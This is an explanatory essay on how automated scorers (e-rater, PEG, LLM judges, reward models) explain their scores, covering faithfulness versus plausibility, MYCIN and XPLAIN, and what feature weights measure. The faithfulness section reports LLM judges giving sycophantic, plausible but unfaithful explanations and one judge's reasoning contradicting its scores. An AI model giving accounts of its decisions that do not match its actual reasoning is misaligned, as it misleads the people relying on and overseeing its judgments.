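# Explaining the decisions of automated evaluators: feature weights, written critiques and the reasons behind a score

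## Automated evaluators and what it means to interpret one

An automated evaluator is a program that assigns a score, a grade or a preference to a piece of work, such as a school essay, a spoken answer in a language test, a recorded lesson or a reply from another AI model. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, trace the field back to 1966, when Ellis Page showed that a program's essay grades were indistinguishable from those of human raters. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English, has scored essays with a program called e-rater since 1999.

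To interpret an evaluator is to explain its scores to someone, such as the student who received the grade or the college that relies on it. Explanations take two main forms. Numerical explanations give the amount that each measured feature of the work, such as its length or rate of spelling errors, added to or subtracted from the score. Written critiques describe in free text what is good or deficient in the work. How much a reader can learn from either form depends a good deal on the kind of program that produced the score.

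### Kinds of evaluator

A feature-based scoring engine, such as the version of e-rater that Attali and Burstein describe, measures a fixed list of properties and combines them by a formula. To measure grammar, e-rater counts the errors, adds one (so that an error-free essay does not produce a zero), divides by the number of words and takes a logarithm. To measure organisation, it compares the essay with a five-paragraph template of an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A missing part lowers the value, but a fourth main point does not raise it. The program then standardises every feature, expressing each value as a distance from the average essay in units of the typical spread. Finally, it takes a weighted average of the features and rescales the result so that its scores have the same mean and spread as a human rater's.

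None of this involves understanding the essay. The measured features are proxies for qualities, such as fluency or good organisation, that the program cannot measure directly. ETS tells its customers in *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* that the engine cannot read, and recommends it for tasks that test the quality of writing rather than the correctness of claims.

Engines of this type are still in use. *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* (Manna, 2025) describes the one that scores writing in the current TOEFL alongside human raters. The engine learns from human-scored responses how to map features to scores. The manual gives examples of these features under each heading of the scoring rubric, which sets out the criteria and describes the levels of performance. Under "Content", where the rubric for one task asks for relevant and well-elaborated explanations, it lists the number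 of sentences, the coherence of the discourse and the similarity of the response to the question. Ren (2026), in *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*, objects that a longer but only loosely related response could do well on such measures. IELTS, a rival test, published that comparison, so it calls for some caution, but the objection is based on ETS's own list. It is hard to judge how far human raters compensate for this weakness, because ETS has not published how much of the scoring they do.

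A fine-tuned text model has no such list. Its developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on scored essays to predict the score from the words themselves. Older models of this kind, such as BERT and DeBERTa, often accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. *Empirical Comparison of Encoder-Based Language Models and Feature-Based Supervised Machine Learning Approaches* treats this as their main limitation for long essays.

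That comparison, published in 2026, tests such models against feature-based methods on the same long essays, since it is not obvious that the text models do better once an essay exceeds the limit. On short answers they do well. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, tested several on ten school exam questions and measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The fine-tuned models averaged between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.88 between two human raters. But the text models are less transparent, because the score is computed from billions of learned numbers (hundreds of millions for BERT), none of which has a name like "organisation".

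An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates work on instruction, usually with a written reason. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, reduce the many variants to one scheme:

(result, explanation, feedback) = Evaluate(type, criteria, item, references)

The type determines whether the judge scores one item, compares two, or ranks a list. References, such as a model answer, are optional. In the output, the explanation gives reasons for the result ("the score is low because the evidence is thin"), while feedback suggests what to change ("add a study"). The two are easily confused, and a critique often contains both. Li and colleagues also warn that different types of judging may disagree. A judge may give one answer a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the second in a direct comparison.

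In the exam-question test by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4.1 received the rubric and ten sample answers for each score but averaged only 0.63. That model dates from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Apart from accuracy, a judge is attractive because it needs little or no training data for a new task and writes out its reasons.

Reward models produce scores for a different customer, another AI model in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual construction. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then train a language model with a small extra layer, which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a single number r, so that the chosen answers get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of preference:

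P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A gets a reward of 2.0 and answer B gets 1.0, the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards does not change this prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A reward of 2.0 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike a 3 on a six-point rubric, and explaining it requires explaining why one answer scored higher than another.

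An ordinary reward model outputs a score without reasons. *SHE* (2025), a study of relevance in online shopping search, reports this as an obstacle because the researchers could not find out why their model gave the scores it did, and so could not diagnose its mistakes. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning, so a low score at least identifies a particular step. Developers can also use an LLM judge as a "generative" reward model, which writes an assessment before its verdict. In *SHE*, this version did slightly better than the one that returned only a number (77.66 against 77.31 on a measure of classification accuracy).

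### The uniforms essay

In an invented example, a student writes an essay arguing that uniforms improve school results, and two evaluators mark it out of 6.

One is a linear scorer, a much simplified feature-based engine. It measures the essay's length (L), the number of phrases that usually introduce evidence, such as "according to" (E), and the rate of errors (M), and standardises all three. Its formula is

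score = 3.5 + 0.6L + 0.5E − 0.4M

An essay that is average in every respect gets 3.5. The uniforms essay is somewhat long, has few evidence phrases and contains more errors than most:

| Feature | Standardised value | Feature weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length (L) | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Evidence phrases (E) | −1.2 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Error rate (M) | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The contributions sum to −0.5, and the score is 3.0.

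The other evaluator is an LLM judge. It also gives the essay a 3, and writes: "the evidence is thin".

The two agree on the mark, but their explanations differ even though both concern evidence. The table records a calculation in which the largest deduction is for evidence phrases, and counting those phrases does not assess the evidence. The judge's remark is about evidence, but it does not record any calculation.

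### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work had often mixed up. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that led to the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

The table for the uniforms essay is faithful because the linear scorer calculates 3.0 by adding exactly those numbers to 3.5. It may not be very plausible, since the essay gains 0.3 points for being long, which few teachers would defend. The table is also faithful only from the three measured values onward, and does not show how the program obtained them. If the program counts "according to my brother" as an evidence phrase, the −0.6 is still arithmetically exact.

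The judge's remark, by contrast, may be a fair criticism that doesn't explain the score. Suppose the judge raises the essay's mark from 3 to 4 when someone corrects only the spelling, but leaves it at 3 when the same person instead adds two good studies to the original draft. A teacher would still agree that "the evidence is thin" in the original, but that wouldn't be what held the score down.

Jacovi and Goldberg define fidelity as the degree to which a surrogate model reproduces the original model's decisions. A surrogate is a simple model that researchers fit to imitate the scores of an opaque one. If a researcher used the linear formula as a surrogate for the LLM judge, and the rounded results matched the judge's marks on 90 essays out of 100, the fidelity would be 90%. The uniforms essay would be one of the matches. Yet the judge's marks might not depend on evidence phrases at all. If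 students who write "according to" also tend to argue better, a formula that counts the phrase will tend to match a judge that responds to the argument. The two would give different marks to an essay full of such phrases with no evidence behind them.

High fidelity supports a claim of faithfulness only if models that make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this as an assumption behind much of the field's testing, but take no position on whether it is sound. It looks doubtful as a general rule. Drawing conclusions from disagreement is safer, because if the formula and the judge give an essay different scores, the formula cannot be a complete account of the judge.

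Asking people whether an explanation is good does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend the warning to experiments that measure whether explanations help users perform a task. In their imaginary example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they trust the right answers more often and perform better, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

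The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters most for written critiques, because language models are good at writing fluent, agreeable prose. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes these models' explanations of their own outputs as highly plausible but questionably faithful, and attributes part of their appeal to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter the user. Plausibility also varies with the reader. A layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor sees the flaw in its reasoning. In preliminary experiments for *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), the written reasoning of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was frequently inconsistent with the score it returned. The experimenters saw no such problem in the other models they tested, and used a different model for that part of the study.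 Such inconsistencies are easy to catch, but a critique that matches its score may be no more faithful.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a court that receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the court will wrongly believe it knows the basis of the prediction.

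They propose to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task or range of inputs, rather than treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simpler than the model must lose information, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two disagree. For example, an LLM judge's remarks could be a reliable guide to its marks when the problem is spelling but a poor one when the problem is evidence.

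### How it works, what produced the score, and whether the score is right

Someone who asks for an explanation of a score may want to know how the evaluator works in general or what produced that particular score. For the linear scorer, the formula answers the first question, and it shows that length has the largest weight. The answer to the second question depends on the essay. Evidence phrases moved the uniforms essay's score most, by −0.6 compared with +0.3 for length, because the essay is much further from the average on phrases than on length. Under the same formula, evidence phrases would contribute zero to the score of an essay with an average number of them.

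Or the person may want to know whether the score is justified. Neither the formula nor the table can settle that, because it depends on whether evidence phrases are a fair measure of evidence, whether length deserves credit, and what the rubric requires for a 3. A faithful explanation can reveal a bad score, as the credit for length may do here. A score can also be right even though its explanation is unfaithful. The uniforms essay may deserve a 3 even if the judge based that score on spelling.

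Developers often try to justify a program's scores by showing that they agree with those of human raters. Attali and Burstein, who worked on e-rater at ETS, consider this insufficient. They note that a program that scored essays by length alone could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, and nobody would call it a valid test of writing. Human raters are also fallible, so a program tuned to match them will reproduce some of their faults. Attali and Burstein want other kinds of evidence too, including studies of how a system arrives at its scores and how much each dimension of writing counts. On this view, an explanation of how the evaluator works is only part of the case for its scores.

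### What different people need from an explanation

Kim and colleagues complain that researchers studying explainable scoring have mostly not asked who needs an explanation and for what. They distinguish three groups.

Test takers need different things from summative and formative tests. A summative test, such as a final exam, measures what a student has learned, and its result may have serious consequences. The student needs grounds to trust that the decision was fair, and a way to find errors in it. If the linear scorer overlooked several evidence phrases in the uniforms essay, the student can see from the table which number to dispute. A formative test is practice meant to help the student improve, so the student needs to understand how the essay differs from a better one. The table is not much use for that, since the quickest way to raise E is to scatter "according to" through the text.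 The judge's remark offers more sensible guidance but doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

Assessment developers want to know whether a scoring program picks up evidence of the skill the test is supposed to measure. An explanation may reveal that a model has learned a bias related to how some groups of students respond, or that its scores have become less stable as the population of test takers changed. It can also show developers which parts of the program they can reuse for a new task. Reward-model developers are in much the same position, as the complaint in *SHE* illustrates.

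Test users are the teachers, administrators and policymakers who choose a test or act on its results. They need evidence that the features and the scoring logic cover what the rubric describes. Ren's objection to the TOEFL engine concerns this coverage rather than any one candidate's score.

The groups can overlap. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) examines automated scoring of lessons, where teachers are the ones being assessed. It argues that they must be able to understand, trust and contest the judgments, a demand that the EU's AI Act now reflects. Practice has lagged behind such demands. In 2023, the US National Center for Education Statistics ran a competition for programs that score open-ended mathematics answers. Kim and colleagues report that several entries came close to human accuracy, but none met the interpretability criteria.

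### Four principles for interpretable scoring

From these needs Kim and colleagues derive four principles, which they kept in the version published in 2026 as *Interpretability from the Ground Up*.

- **Faithful.** An explanation should accurately reflect the computation behind the score. This is Jacovi and Goldberg's notion, and Kim and colleagues regard all the other benefits as dependent on it.
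- **Grounded.** The features that the program starts from should represent "human-understandable, explicitly identifiable elements of student work and item task".
- **Traceable.** The program should consist of separate steps, each of them a well-defined piece of reasoning from evidence, on clearly specified inputs.
- **Interchangeable.** A person should be able to carry out any of the steps in the program's place.

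The linear scorer does well by this standard. A reader can find its features in the essay, and its steps are counting, standardising, multiplying and adding. A teacher can also do one of these steps by hand. Suppose the teacher recounts the evidence phrases and finds several that the program missed, so that the corrected value of E is −0.2. The contribution of E changes from −0.6 to −0.1, which accounts for the whole rise in the score from 3.0 to 3.5.

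Kim and colleagues' leading example of unfaithful explanations is those that people obtain by prompting a large language model (LLM), even where the model's scores are accurate. They argue that such explanations often fail to reflect the model's actual reasoning, and that small changes in the prompt's wording can alter its judgments. They are nearly as critical of numerical methods that estimate each feature's importance after the fact or highlight influential words in the text, because these methods do not let anyone inspect the program's reasoning step by step or intervene to correct it. Their demanding standard rules out most of what is offered as explanation in automated scoring. Kim and colleagues built a short-answer scorer, AnalyticScore, to show that a program can meet it.

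Some features used in practice are hard to classify as interpretable or not. Kim and colleagues object to using the similarity between two sentence embeddings (long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of sentences) as a feature, because the value has no clear meaning in words. The 2006 version of e-rater included a less opaque feature of this kind, which measured how similar an essay's vocabulary was to that of top-scoring essays. A reader can understand the idea but would struggle to identify the part of the essay that produced a value of 0.2.

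Kim and colleagues also say that a program may satisfy all four principles and still fail the people who depend on it, because the validity of a score needs support from many sources. One reason is that they use "grounded" to describe features. Evidence phrases are grounded in this sense because anyone can find them on the page. Grounding a criticism takes more than this, since it means tying the criticism to evidence in the work, to a norm (the standard that makes a property a merit or a fault, along with its conditions and exceptions), and to the reason that the norm applies in this case. The −0.6 for evidence phrases is grounded in Kim and colleagues' sense, but the linear scorer doesn't explain why an essay about school uniforms should cite evidence or how much is enough.

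## Knowing what is wrong and knowing why it is wrong

Suppose the student who wrote the uniforms essay asks why it got a 3. The essay's only evidence that uniforms improve results is one school where exam results rose in the year after uniforms were introduced. The answer to the student could take at least five forms.

| What the student learns | Answer |
|---|---|
| The score | The essay got 3 out of 6. |
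| What produced the score | The linear scorer's largest deduction was 0.6, for a shortage of evidence phrases. |
| The fault in the work | The evidence is thin, since it consists of one school's results before and after. |
| The norm that makes it a fault | A claim about effects needs evidence against rival explanations. |
| What supports the norm | Results rise for many reasons, such as a new head teacher or an easier exam. They could have risen in the same way if the uniforms had done nothing, and a school that trusted the essay might make parents pay for no benefit. |

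Knowing what is wrong with an essay means knowing that it is deficient and in which respect. Knowing why it is wrong requires knowing the norm that the essay violates and, for a complete understanding, the reasons for that norm. Someone who knows only the norm can tell the student which standard the essay fails to meet, but not why essays should meet it. The linear scorer's calculation explains the evaluator's score, not what makes the essay deficient.

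### The fact and the reason why

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle distinguishes understanding a fact from understanding the reason for it, and shows that a sound argument can establish a fact without explaining it. For example, things that do not twinkle are near, the planets do not twinkle, and so the planets are near. The conclusion follows, but the planets are not near because they don't twinkle. The reversed argument does explain its conclusion: the planets are near, near things do not twinkle, and so the planets do not twinkle. In another translation, Aristotle calls what this argument proves "the reasoned fact".

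A shortage of phrases that introduce evidence, such as "according to", may be a fairly reliable sign of a weak essay, but it isn't what makes the essay weak. If anything, the weakness explains the shortage, since a student with little evidence has few occasions to use these phrases.

Aristotle also shows how an apparent reason can fail, using the claim that a wall does not breathe because it is not an animal. If that were the reason, being an animal would explain breathing, but not every animal breathes. The same check works on the essay. If its fault were that it cites no studies, citing studies would fix it. But citing a study that followed ten schools before and after they adopted uniforms, with no other schools for comparison, would not fix it, because results might have been rising everywhere.

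The parallel is limited because Aristotle's standard examples of a reason are causes, such as the earth blocking the sun's light in a lunar eclipse. A norm doesn't cause anything in the essay, and someone who asks why thin evidence is a fault wants a justification.

For the philosopher Alison Hills, understanding why something is so takes more than believing correctly that p because q. Here p might be "the essay's evidence is inadequate" and q "it does not rule out other explanations". A person who understands can also explain why p, do the same in similar cases, and conclude that p on finding out that q. Hills treats moral understanding as understanding why a moral claim is true, and Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, reports that most recent work on the subject shares this assumption. The account therefore covers claims about what people ought to do as well as factual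 claims.

*Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that philosophers almost all agree that a person can have an accurate explanation without understanding it, for instance by memorizing it. Philosophers widely attribute this lack of understanding to missing reasoning abilities. They agree less on whether these abilities go beyond what it takes to know a correct explanation. That dispute makes little difference to the study of evaluators, because on either view understanding shows in what someone can do with a reason.

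### MYCIN and the tetracycline rule

Builders of medical programs ran into the same distinction in the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating infections, used hundreds of if–then rules that its developers got from experts. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, examines one of the simplest: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline (an antibiotic). MYCIN did not contain the reason for this rule, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth.

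When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY to get an explanation. In one consultation it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The first WHY produced a rule that used the answer to determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed. The second produced a rule that used that result to determine whether the patient had received steroids. The third produced a rule by which, in some cases of bacterial meningitis, steroids are evidence for *E. coli* and two other organisms. These answers were accurate, but MYCIN answered every WHY by showing the rule that needed the information. Typing WHY again would never have revealed that steroids point to those bacteria because they impair the body's control of organisms that normally live in it.

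Clancey discovered the gap while building GUIDON, a program to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. The plan had seemed straightforward, but MYCIN's explanation facility helped students surprisingly little. Wallis and Shortliffe make a similar point about MYCIN's rule for combining two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside. The rule does not mention that the drugs reinforce each other against a serious type of infection. Experts know this, but a novice may need to be told in order to understand the decision.

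Some rules need little support. One of MYCIN's rules was that a male patient is not pregnant, and Clancey thinks it is enough to identify this kind of rule as a fact about the world. Rules that rest on a causal process need more support, because someone who knows the process also knows when to set the rule aside. A doctor may have to prescribe tetracycline to a child if the infection might be fatal and the drug would only stain the child's teeth. The doctor can deliberately break the rule against prescribing it because they understand what the rule assumes.

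### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, tried to close this gap for a program that advised on digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat but can cause dangerous rhythms if the dose is too high. An older version of the program, the Digitalis Advisor, lowered the dose for patients likely to be sensitive to the drug. It could print its steps in English. For calcium, it printed that if the blood level was above 10, the program set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Like the table of contributions for the uniforms essay, the printout described the calculation accurately but didn't give the reason for it.

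Users wanted to know the reasons for the program's recommendations. In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows asked questions aloud as they ran the program, and Swartout tried to answer them. One asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction in dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer, because the programmers had used medical reasons to write the code but the code did not need them to run. Swartout compares such programs to a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why the baking powder is there.

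Swartout's solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from two bodies of knowledge. The "domain model" held facts, for instance that low potassium, high calcium and digitalis all increase the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can be fatal. The "domain principles" prescribed what to do, for instance that the dose of a drug should be reduced if the patient has a finding that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN searched the domain model for such findings, identified low potassium and high calcium, and wrote a step to reduce the dose for each.

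When a user asked why the new advisor needed the patient's potassium level, it could print the causal chain and the action that followed from it. These explanations were faithful as well as informative because they came from the record of how XPLAIN had derived the code. Swartout had considered the simpler method of attaching prepared text to each part of a program, but programmers can change the code and the text independently, so the text may no longer match what the program does.

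XPLAIN's justifications had limits. When the advisor needed a numerical constant, XPLAIN prompted the developer for one, so it could justify reducing a dose but not the size of the reduction. It also took its principles as given. The method depends on someone writing down a field's facts and principles in advance. Medical textbooks already describe causes, but it's less clear who would write the equivalent for school essays.

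### Describing a rule and justifying it

Many current evaluators learn their rules from data, so there may be no author who had reasons to record. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that critics of such systems often confuse two problems. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too many, too complex and too entangled for a person to follow, and the remedy is a sensible description of them. A model is nonintuitive if a person can follow the rules but can't see why they should hold. Selbst and Barocas discuss a finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. The pattern is easy to understand, but it is unclear why it exists or whether an employer would be justified in using it to choose staff, and a better description of the pattern would not answer either question.

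Selbst and Barocas find that both the law and the technical methods of explanation concentrate almost entirely on description. People then judge what is described by intuition, usually without noticing. Their best-known example is a model that predicted complications from pneumonia and associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about the two diseases can tell that something has gone wrong. The pattern in the data was real, because asthma patients monitored their breathing, went to hospital earlier and received faster, more focused treatment. Readers of the model's description could see the pattern, but they needed their own medical knowledge to recognize it as a problem. Selbst and Barocas ask what doctors would have made of a similar link with skin cancer, which nobody can readily explain.

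The same thing can happen with the uniforms table. A reader who sees −0.6 for evidence phrases is likely to think that arguments need evidence, and to feel that the table has given a reason, but the reader supplied that norm. If the scorer had subtracted 0.6 for semicolons, the table would describe the calculation just as well, but most readers wouldn't know why semicolons should lower the score.

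Selbst and Barocas want developers to answer the question "Why are these the rules?" by documenting how they built a model, including the constraints on their choices and the options they rejected. For the linear scorer, such records might show that the developers chose the weights to match human raters' marks. That would explain where the weights came from, but agreement with raters is not enough to justify them. Clancey came to a similarly modest view of the reasons behind MYCIN's rules, which the researchers had seen in the 1970s as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls them design rationales, written after the fact, which help readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it right.

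### Four tests of knowing why

Together, these accounts suggest four things that someone who knows why something is wrong can do. A useful comparison is a novice marker who has memorized one line of a rubric: "claims are supported by relevant and sufficient evidence". The novice correctly tells the student that the uniforms essay falls short of this standard.

One ability Hills expects of anyone who understands is handling a new case. Clancey gives a medical example, in which a form of meningitis associated with California's San Joaquin Valley appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not been to the valley. This "violates all the rules", but a doctor who knew how the disease spreads could accept that unusual winds had carried the organism to the patients. For the markers, the new case might be an essay arguing that free breakfasts improve attendance, supported by before-and-after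 statistics from five schools. Someone who knows why the uniforms essay is weak will see the same fault here, while the novice will probably be satisfied by the five statistics.

A person who knows why a rule exists can also recognise an exception, as a doctor does when prescribing tetracycline to a child in danger. Suppose another essay on uniforms says that a boy missed an exam because his school sent him home for wearing trainers. This claim about an effect rests on a single case, with no comparison. Comparisons are normally needed because something else might have caused the result, but here no other cause is plausible. A novice who knows only the rule may well call the evidence insufficient.

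Criteria can also conflict. Suppose the uniforms essay is close to its word limit, and the student has room for either a comparison with another school or a conclusion, both of which the rubric lists. A marker who knows what each is for can see that the comparison would give the main claim some support, while a conclusion that only repeats the claim would add little. The novice knows only that both are listed, and rubrics often give no rule for choosing between criteria.

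The last ability is predicting which change would improve the quality of the essay. The student could add three more schools whose results rose after they introduced uniforms, or one neighbouring school without uniforms whose results stayed flat. The neighbouring school is the better addition because it counts against the possibility that results were rising everywhere. The novice, who can only advise "more evidence", would probably choose the three. The formula alone is enough to predict the linear scorer's mark, which might well be higher with the three schools because they would probably add more evidence phrases.

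Knowing why something is wrong comes in degrees. The novice could do better by memorising the norm itself, that a claim about effects needs evidence against rival explanations, and might then catch the fault in the breakfast essay. But the novice would still make the mistake about the boy in trainers. That essay also offers no evidence against rival explanations, and the novice would have to know the reasons for the norm to see why it needs none.

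The tests should use cases that the person has not seen before, because someone with a good memory could pass any fixed set. A failure is ambiguous, because a marker may know the norm but not know that some years' exams are easier than others. Some experts would pass but be unable to state their reasons. The tests can also be given to a program, but passing them would not show that an LLM judge's critiques are faithful.

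### Whether a reliable evaluator needs reasons

An evaluator that is nearly always right may not need reasons for some tasks, such as sorting thousands of ordinary essays into six bands. Aristotle concedes in *Metaphysics* that people with experience often succeed better than people who have theory without it, because a doctor has to cure Callias or Socrates rather than humanity in general. Clancey finds something similar in the diagnosis of meningitis, where experts tend to move directly from observations to conclusions. A student who reasoned through every ordinary case from first principles would be slow. MYCIN also performed well without the reasons behind its rules.

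However, an evaluator that has been reliable on one kind of case may become unreliable when the cases change. Asthma predicted survival in the pneumonia data because hospitals treated asthma patients quickly. A hospital that relied on the model to send those patients home would remove the care that had made the prediction true. Evidence phrases would likewise lose their value if students learned to scatter them through their essays. Selbst and Barocas add that even lasting accuracy does not settle whether the basis for a decision is fair.

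Aristotle also held that the ability to teach is a sign of knowledge, and that people who have only experience lack it. GUIDON partly supports this, since rules that worked well for giving advice were poor teaching material. The objection therefore holds for an evaluator that only sorts familiar work, but is much weaker where students have to learn from the result or want to dispute it.

### Where the reasons stop

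Another worry is that one can always ask "why" again. Clancey admits that a full explanation of the tetracycline rule would soon get into the theory of chemical bonds, and that there is no natural limit to the detail. In practice people stop when an explanation connects with something they already know. Most are satisfied to hear that the drug discolours teeth, and do not ask why that is undesirable. Explanations often connect to a more general idea rather than a finer detail. Discoloured teeth, nausea and diarrhoea are all undesirable changes to the body, and such changes account for most of MYCIN's rules against giving particular antibiotics.

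People stop asking why once an explanation is familiar, but a familiar explanation isn't necessarily a good one. Medical students long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, although Clancey still considers it a useful memory aid. Selbst and Barocas similarly warn that intuition produces stories that feel coherent but are unreliable.

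A better rule is to stop when a further answer would not change the decision. A doctor treating a six-year-old for a minor infection can stop at the drug's effect on teeth. A doctor considering a new drug from the same family might have to go further, since the chemistry could determine whether that drug has the same effect. A marker can usually stop after pointing out that exam results rise for many reasons, without giving a theory of causation. But if the student replies that the essay was meant as a persuasive speech, in which one vivid example is enough, the marker also has to explain what the assignment was for, and the two may disagree about that.

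## What a feature weight measures

Developers usually obtain a linear scorer's weights by fitting its formula to marks that people have already given. The weights therefore summarise a pattern in one set of essays and marks. How much a reader can learn from them about good writing depends on how that pattern arose.

### How developers fit a linear scorer

Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, sets out the procedure behind the first essay-scoring program, Project Essay Grade (PEG). At least four teachers independently judged each of 272 essays from an American high school. Page's team guessed which countable properties might go along with those judgments, and wrote routines to measure thirty of them, from the number of commas to the average length of a word. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards so that the computer could read them. The last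 step was multiple regression, which takes a formula of the form

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀

and finds the constant b and the weights w that make the squared differences between the formula's scores and the teachers' scores add up to the smallest total.

Weights can be raw or standardised. Suppose the essays behind the linear scorer average 500 words, 8 evidence phrases and 3 errors per 100 words, with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 100 words, 5 phrases and 2 errors. In raw units, the formula becomes

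score = 0.3 + 0.006 × words + 0.1 × evidence phrases − 0.2 × errors per 100 words

With 550 words, 2 evidence phrases and 4 errors per 100 words, the uniforms essay still gets 3.0. A raw weight shows how much the score changes for each extra word or phrase, so its size depends on the unit. The raw weight for length, 0.006, is much smaller than the 0.1 for evidence phrases, even though length makes more difference over the range of essays that students write. The standardised weights can be compared directly, and they are 0.6 for length, 0.5 for evidence phrases and −0.4 for errors.

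A standardised weight depends on how much the feature varies across the essays. If the same program marked an exam with a strict word limit, where the standard deviation of length was 20 words, the raw weight would still be 0.006 but the standardised weight would fall from 0.6 to 0.12.

In raw units, evidence phrases contribute 0.1 × −6 = −0.6 to the uniforms essay's score, because the essay has 6 fewer of them than average. The average essay is only one possible comparison. Compared with an essay that has no evidence phrases, the uniforms essay gains 0.2 for its two. Both figures are correct, but a student would probably read the first as a penalty and the second as credit.

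Attali and Burstein express e-rater's weights as percentages of the total standardised weight. By that convention, the linear scorer's weights are 40% for length, 33% for evidence phrases and 27% for errors. These percentages describe the formula and do not mean that 40% of the uniforms essay's score came from its length.

### What a weight allows a reader to predict

Suppose two essays from the same population have the same length and error rate, but one is a standard deviation higher in evidence phrases. The weight of 0.5 predicts that human raters will give that essay half a point more. The condition that the other features stay the same is essential. Without it, the relationship between a feature and the score can look very different, as some of Page's results show:

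| Feature in PEG | Correlation with teachers' ratings | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Words from a list of common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | −0.12 | 0.06 |

Essays with many common words got clearly lower ratings, yet the weight for common words is close to zero, probably because common words are short and the word-length features already carry most of the same information. Someone who saw only the weight might conclude that the teachers hardly cared about vocabulary. For subordinating conjunctions, such as "although", the weight even has the opposite sign to the feature's relationship with the ratings. With thirty features and only 272 essays, a weight as small as 0.06 could easily be due to chance.

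A weight describes a cause of the program's score, but neither column shows that a feature makes an essay better. The number of commas correlated at 0.34 with the ratings, probably because stronger writers write more sentences that need them. Scattering commas through a weak essay would not improve it, but it would raise its PEG score slightly, because commas had a weight of 0.09.

### Trins and proxes

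Page coined "trin" for a property of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of word choice, and "prox" for a measurable proxy for a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. PEG was meant to simulate teachers' ratings "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced".

PEG did this well, even on 138 essays that Page's team had not used to fit the weights. The team also asked 32 English teachers to help rate 256 essays for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity. The same thirty proxes predicted creativity (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as they predicted mechanics (0.69), although critics had expected a computer to fail on creativity. None of the thirty measures originality, but the students whom teachers found creative presumably also tended to use longer and more varied words.

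E-rater's features are more obviously linked to good writing, but they are still proxies. Attali and Burstein measure the development of ideas by the average number of words in each part of the argument, such as a main point or its support. Repeating a supporting idea in different words raises this average as much as adding a reason. Aull (2024), in *Retrospective. Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*, cites a 2013 paper in which ETS's own researchers acknowledged that scoring systems do not explicitly evaluate reasoning, the strength of evidence or the accuracy of information. Aull worries that when the automated score is the only score, whatever the program leaves out stops counting as part of writing.

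A prox can rise sharply without any change in its trin, as the uniforms essay shows. Suppose the student inserts ten phrases such as "according to many people" and cuts the same number of words elsewhere. The count of evidence phrases rises from 2 to 12, E rises from −1.2 to 0.8, and its contribution goes from −0.6 to +0.4. The score rises from 3.0 to 4.0, although the essay's only evidence is still one school's results.

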